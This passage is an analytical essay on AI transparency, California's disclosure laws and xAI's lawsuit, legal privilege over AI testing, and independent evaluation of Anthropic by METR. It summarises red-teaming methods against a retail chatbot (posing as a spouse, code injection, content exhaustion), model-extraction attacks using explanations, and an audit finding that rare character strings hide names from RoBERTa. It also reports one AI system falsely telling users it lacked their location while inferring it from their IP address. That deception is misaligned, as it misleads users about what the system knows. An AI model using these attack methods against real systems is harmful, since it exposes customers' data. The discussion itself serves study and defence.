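Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) later reviewed 25 studies in *SoK* and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. They wanted researchers to compare the same attacker with and without explanations, which many studies fail to do. In one of the better-controlled comparisons, explanations raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, a real gain but far less dramatic than a hundredfold saving in queries.

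Oksuz and colleagues also described attackers who work out explanations from a model's ordinary answers, so the danger remains even if a company stops offering explanations. Other attackers steal or intercept an explanation written for someone else and use it to infer that person's data. In the loan example this would be easy, because a contribution of 50 points from income means the applicant earns $50,000.

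These success rates do not apply directly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The gradient attacks need a number for each input, which a chatbot does not supply when it gives its reasons in words. A written explanation might still disclose private or proprietary information, but researchers would have to measure that risk separately.

### Harm to the company and harm to the public

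Burt's essay treats harm to the company and harm to the public together, though disclosure often causes one without the other. If a competitor copies a lender's model, the lender loses some of its investment, but borrowers may benefit from the competition. If an attacker identifies a patient in the training data, the patient is harmed even if the company never pays for it. When a disclosure leads to a justified lawsuit, the company loses money, while the public gets the accountability it wanted from transparency. Burt's advice to count the costs makes sense for a company, but a legislature that used the company's figures would require too little disclosure.

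Cofone, an Oxford law professor, accepts in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that even engineers often cannot explain why a complex model gave a particular answer. But they can still report what data went into the model, how they tested it and how often it is wrong. A company that withholds this information has chosen to do so, and Cofone thinks it should have to justify the choice.

Companies often reply that people would game a system they understood. According to Cofone, this is a good reason for secrecy only if people can easily change what the model measures without becoming better candidates. The argument usually fails for credit scoring, because an applicant who starts paying bills on time is a safer borrower. It is much stronger for fraud detection, because a criminal who learns that a bank checks transfers above $10,000 can avoid the check by sending $9,000 twice.

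Cofone treats trade secrets in a similar way. Secrecy is often legitimate for consumer products in competitive markets, but it is harder to defend when a government pays for the system or when the system helps decide who gets credit, a job or insurance. Companies can also disclose different things to different people. The public might see how many applicants a system rejects in each group, while independent auditors examine the code under a confidentiality agreement.

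The main example is nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. A US Senate inquiry found that the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. In a lawsuit, patients allege that about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but that fewer than one in 500 patients appealed. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal policies, training materials and other documents.

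The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates the tool's error rate, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even so, the rising refusals could have given regulators a reason to investigate years earlier. Publishing data on the refusals would have increased UnitedHealth's risk of being sued, but it would not have given attackers the gradients they need to copy a model. Burt would have the company consider the legal risk, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold the data from patients.

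Disclosure can still create problems that nobody has prepared for. Amazon abandoned an AI hiring project when it found that its models were biased against women, because most of the people in the training data were men. Opening a model can reveal this kind of history, and the organisation then has to deal with the practices behind it as well as the software. An accurate explanation may also hurt the person who receives it. If a computer predicts with 98% certainty that a patient will die within 30 days, the patient needs a doctor to convey and interpret the news. Companies and public bodies therefore need people who can help others understand a model's explanations, and a plan for correcting the problems those explanations reveal.

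### Compulsory disclosure in California

Burt was writing for companies that could largely decide for themselves how much to reveal. California has since required AI developers to disclose some information.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about the safety of their models. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that developers can redact trade secrets from these documents, and that the government must leave trade secrets out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve" that may also weaken transparency. They fit Burt's advice to control who sees what, but a reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing passage contains a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. SB 53 remains in force, and xAI's lawsuit over California's other disclosure law does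 not challenge it directly.

Since 1 January 2026, that other law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and lists twelve topics. For example, developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

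These summaries contain no gradients or influence scores, so the attacks described above do not apply to them, but Burt's third risk does. For example, an illustrator who suspects a company trained its model on her drawings may find in a summary a source and a collection period to investigate, though the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In xAI's view, forced publication takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague. Sokhansanj thought the property claim might gain strength from the law's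 application to models that companies released before it existed. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that compliance destroys trade secrets.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He also wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the disclosed information to make a useful evaluation, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but this was not enough for him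 to block the law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still has not named a secret it would have to publish. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reported, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

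So far the summaries reveal little. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and xAI has posted a similarly general one. Summaries this vague do little for the illustrator and are unlikely to help a competitor much. If California demands more detail, the benefit to the public and the risk to developers will probably grow together, in line with Burt's paradox.

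The appeal could affect far more than training data. xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason for the law and a rule closely fitted to that reason. Bernal applied an intermediate test, which requires a substantial public interest and a rule no broader than necessary. California prefers the lenient test that courts use for purely factual commercial disclosures. If the judges choose strict scrutiny and strike the law down, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could be vulnerable too, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even the intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to challenge and delay disclosure laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. If xAI wins only on trade secrets or vagueness, AB 2013 could fall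 with less risk to the other laws.

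## Lawyers, legal privilege and the testing of AI systems

California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, but not what they learn by testing their models. Burt, who sells both legal advice and testing software, wants lawyers to direct those tests so that legal privilege can protect the results.

### What privilege protects

US law offers two separate protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications, spoken or written, made to get or give legal advice. It can extend to a consultant whose expertise the lawyer needs, such as a data scientist. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. An opponent can overcome this protection by showing that they have a substantial need for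 the material and cannot get its equivalent by other means without undue hardship.

Neither protection covers the underlying facts. Suppose a lawyer hires a data scientist to test a lender's model, and the data scientist reports that it rejects women twice as often as men. If privilege applies, the lender can withhold the report. It cannot use privilege to withhold its records of who applied and who got a loan, and a rejected applicant's expert can calculate the same rates from those records. But the applicant has to pay for that expert and does not get to read the data scientist's report.

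A company can also lose attorney-client privilege by showing a privileged communication to an outsider, while work product may stay protected unless it reaches an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that has shown a report to a regulator can still withhold it from people who sue.

### Burt's case for putting lawyers in charge

Burt argues that the law can seem to reward ignorance, because a company that tests its model and finds a fault has created evidence that it knew about the fault. Privilege reduces this legal risk of testing. In a passage that The Next Web reproduced, Burt wrote that privilege encourages clients to "fully understand their risks rather than to hide any potential wrongdoings". He cited cybersecurity as a precedent, since legal departments often manage its risk assessments and even the response to a breach, and concluded that companies should handle AI in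 the same way.

Burt also doubts that data scientists know enough law. Five or ten of them can build a model that affects millions of people. He told Fischer in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that they often just search for the best fairness metrics and implement those. A lawyer could tell them which measure a court is likely to use. This is a good reason to involve lawyers early, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because a lawyer can choose the standard for a test even if the company publishes the results.

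The argument from incentives is harder to assess. Burt told Fischer that clients often resist audits. But most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed about cybersecurity thought that a lack of privilege deterred preventive testing more in theory than in practice, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk that a test report would later turn up in court. The fear of creating evidence could matter more for AI, since a cyberattack can shut down a company's own business, whereas a biased hiring tool may cost its owner nothing until somebody sues.

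### Testing a chatbot for leaks of personal data

Burt's firm applied his approach through red teaming, deliberately probing a system to find harmful behaviour before others do. The team begins by choosing "degradation objectives", the most worrying harms the system might cause. No team can test every weakness, so it ranks these harms and starts with the highest-ranked. ZwillGen's *A Guide to Red Teaming GenAI, Part 1* (2024) recommends that lawyers, data scientists, project managers, procurement staff and the unit that will use the system all contribute. Common objectives include bias, copyright infringement and misleading consumers.

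If a retailer's chatbot can look up customers' orders, one objective might be to make it give one customer another customer's address. The lawyers then estimate the liability. Privacy laws may apply if an output identifies someone, and if the retailer has promised to keep addresses confidential, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive. A South Korean company has already shut down a chatbot that exposed personal information, and in 2021 the commission forced another company to stop using a model it had trained on personal data without consent. The lawyers would therefore rank a leaked address well above a rude reply, which might embarrass the retailer but would probably break no law.

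Next, the testers try to make the chatbot leak information. One might pose as a customer's spouse or a delivery driver. *How to Red Team a Gen AI Model* (Burt, 2024) also covers code injection, in which a prompt contains or imitates computer code, and content exhaustion, which overwhelms a model with text. The team records every prompt, every reply and the version of the system. In ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), Burt stressed that without standard records the testers cannot understand their results or explain them to the engineers. He also recommended more testing for riskier systems, often by outsiders.

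Suppose six of 1,000 attempts reveal an address. The engineers restrict the chatbot's access to orders, and another 1,000 attempts reveal none. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, so if customers made 100,000 similar requests a month, there might be up to 300 leaks. A lawyer's advice on whether the retailer can accept that risk has a strong claim to privilege, but the chatbot's records of real customers' conversations do not.

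*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and co-authors, reviewed industry practice and research and found that red teams differed in their purpose, methods and reporting. It argued that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". Degradation objectives address part of this criticism because they force a team to decide what it is looking for. Privilege makes the rest of the problem worse. If the retailer announces that it has red-teamed its chatbot but keeps the records confidential, customers cannot tell how many prompts the team tried.

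### The RoBERTa audit

The best public example of this kind of work is IQT Labs' audit of RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In its guide, ZwillGen calls this a public audit "we conducted with In-Q-Tel", which overstates the law firm's role. Brennen writes in *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa, an large language model* that BNH.AI helped define categories of bias and draw up a high-level testing plan.

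RoBERTa is a component for other software, so the auditors had to imagine a use for it. They chose to model the work of an analyst who wants a list of everyone named in a set of documents. According to Calix and Ben-Joseph's *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, the team replaced the characters' names in 13 classic novels with names from various languages. For each language, the team measured recall, the share of names the model found, and divided that by the recall for English names. It borrowed the four-fifths rule from employment law and counted a shortfall as bias only if the ratio fell below 0.8.

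Russian and Arabic names passed, as did names from less common languages such as Finnish and Icelandic. Only names in Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan, failed. The team suspected that the model recognised names by familiar fragments and that some Saisiyat character combinations were rare or absent in its training data. Adding one of these combinations to names from other languages lowered recall for most of them, while adding "son" raised it. Someone could therefore hide a name from the analyst's software by adding a few unusual characters.

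In a second test, a related version of RoBERTa completed the sentence "[name] is carefully holding a ...", and another model scored the sentiment of the result from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names produced negative scores, although names from these languages had passed the first test. Attaching the Saisiyat characters produced negative scores for names from almost every language. IQT Labs (2022) listed this tendency to assign negative sentiment to rare names among its main concerns.

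Calix and Ben-Joseph defended the 0.8 threshold because other researchers had treated differences within a model's margin of error as bias. But a test of statistical significance addresses that problem more directly, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force for a program that finds names. As with hiring tools, a model can pass the rule and still make far more errors for one group than another, which could be a serious problem for an intelligence analyst.

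The lab's earlier audit of FakeFinder, a tool for detecting deepfakes, did include significance tests, which the auditors developed in consultation with Burt's firm. Brennen reported in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that one of the tool's models was over six times more likely to label a genuine video as fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a white one. The firm's methods can evidently find serious problems, at least when a client is willing to look for them.

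The RoBERTa audit also uncovered a security flaw that affected people who had never used the model. Ryan Ashley, an engineer at the lab, discovered that Jupyter Notebook, a program with millions of users, returned hidden files to logged-in users who requested them by name. Ashley alerted the developers and wrote a fix, and the problem was resolved within seven weeks, according to a separate case study, IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*. The lab then published the details. Privilege would not have prohibited any of this, but a lawyer worried about waiving it might have advised the client to say less. Burt told Fischer that, of his clients working out how to audit AI, only IQT Labs was doing so this openly.

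### Legal risks in ordinary use

By 2026 Burt was arguing that red teaming, too, misses most legal risk. Red teaming concentrates on users who try to break the system, but most users are trying to get something done. He made this argument in a paper written with two LuminosAI colleagues for the privacy professionals' association (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*). The paper also discusses guardrails, which are filters that block certain inputs to a model or outputs from it. Guardrails run every time someone uses the system, so they have to be quick and cheap to run, and they mainly catch obvious problems such as hate speech. They can miss dangerous medical advice that a chatbot gives in polite language.

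In the company's version of *AI Guardrails Are Not Enough*, Posniewski, Maietta and Burt (2026) gave two examples from their work. One AI system told users that it had no precise information about their location, then gave directions from a starting point it had inferred from their internet address. Another answered consumers' questions from an approved database. Its answers passed an automatic check that they matched the database, but some were potentially dangerous for the person asking, given the details that person had supplied.

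Both examples show why a company should test normal conversations as well as attacks. The difference between such testing and red teaming is partly just in the name, though. In its 2024 guide, ZwillGen had already told red teams to check whether a model could direct users to the nearest McDonald's without being told their location.

LuminosAI sells automated tests as the remedy. It claims to have more than 100 "legally-aligned provisions", grouped by how a customer uses AI. Those for job interviews, for example, cover illegal questions and consent to recording. In May it launched a product that it says tests live systems continuously and produces a "regulator-ready" record (Burt (2026), in *LuminosAI Launches Monitors to Continuously Test for AI Legal Risk*). These are a vendor's claims, and neither announcement includes the figures a buyer would need on how often the tests miss a violation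 and how often they flag a harmless answer.

A record that a company can give to regulators serves a different purpose from a privileged one, which is meant to stay confidential. A court would probably be reluctant to treat tests that run automatically with every software update as legal advice, because they look like routine engineering. Burt's products seem to depart somewhat from the secrecy he recommended in 2019.

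### What privilege did to cybersecurity

The Next Web predicted in 2019 that, when AI went wrong, lawyers would give the public "the most company-friendly version of what happened" and make sure that nobody learned why a commercial system was biased. The second prediction goes too far, because privilege does not cover facts. But research on cybersecurity, the field Burt uses as a precedent, gives some support to the worry about how lawyers would behave.

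Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers said they were especially unlikely to want one if the client's security had been very poor, which is when the client has most to learn.

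Several lawyers also avoided putting recommendations in writing, because a plaintiff could later point to any that the client had ignored. Many thought a spoken briefing was enough, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. Others said IT staff needed a written report to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Insurers, who could have used the findings to learn which precautions work, almost never received anything in writing.

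Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' in-house general counsel. Even so, the findings raise a difficulty for Burt's advice that companies document everything and work under privilege, because in cybersecurity the desire for confidentiality led many lawyers to document as little as possible.

The lawyers had become more cautious after a case involving the bank Capital One. In July 2019 the bank discovered that someone had stolen the data of about 100 million customers. It hired a law firm the next day, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, but about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm also received it, according to Willkie (2020). Customers who sued the bank demanded a copy.

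The court had to decide whether Mandiant would have prepared a substantially similar report without the prospect of a lawsuit, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*. Mandiant had agreed before the breach to provide some of the same services, which suggested that the bank wanted the report for business reasons. On 25 June 2020 a district judge upheld the order to hand it over, as reported in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

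Most AI testing has a weaker claim to legal protection than the Mandiant report, because it takes place before anything has gone wrong. A company can rarely say it expects a lawsuit over a system that has not failed, so work-product protection seldom applies. Attorney-client privilege is also difficult to establish. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold two years of technology audits, a court found that the audits were normal business functions and that putting lawyers in charge did not change that.

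But one exception suits Burt's method. In a case involving the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected a consultant's communications because the chain's lawyer needed the consultant solely to assess compliance with the payment card industry's security standard. A test of whether a hiring tool complies with discrimination law might qualify too. If engineers also use the results to improve the tool, however, the company will find it harder to argue that it wanted only legal advice.

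One solution is to run separate investigations for legal and business purposes. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a court protected a report written for the company's lawyers because Target had run a separate investigation for the business. An AI company could similarly let its engineers test and document freely, then ask its lawyers for a confidential opinion on the results. This would cost more than a single investigation, and most of the lawyers interviewed said companies did not commonly run two.

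Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law to protect material produced in a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about what happened. A similar rule for AI would preserve the candour that Burt wants without giving companies a reason to put lawyers in charge merely for secrecy.

### Evaluators who can publish

Some AI developers now give outsiders access to their systems and let them publish what they find. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six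 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that they cannot check much of the reasoning. By contrast, a company generally does not have to tell the public that a privileged report exists.

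METR can also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. A lawyer who reached the same conclusion for a client would normally have to keep it confidential.

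An earlier review had stricter formal terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the entire review but made no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The later assessment drew on far more private information, so there was more for Anthropic to remove.

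Before the arrangement was announced, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority is the more serious problem, because an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to avoid offending the company. A regulator with a legal right to enter would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

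Lawyers are no more independent, since they work for the client and the client decides whether to waive privilege. They can tell a company in confidence that it is breaking the law, which is valuable, but the public cannot know whether the company listened. The RoBERTa audit gave outsiders the most to examine, because IQT Labs published its methods as well as its results. IQT Labs was also auditing another company's released model, so it had much less to lose from bad results than a developer testing its own product.
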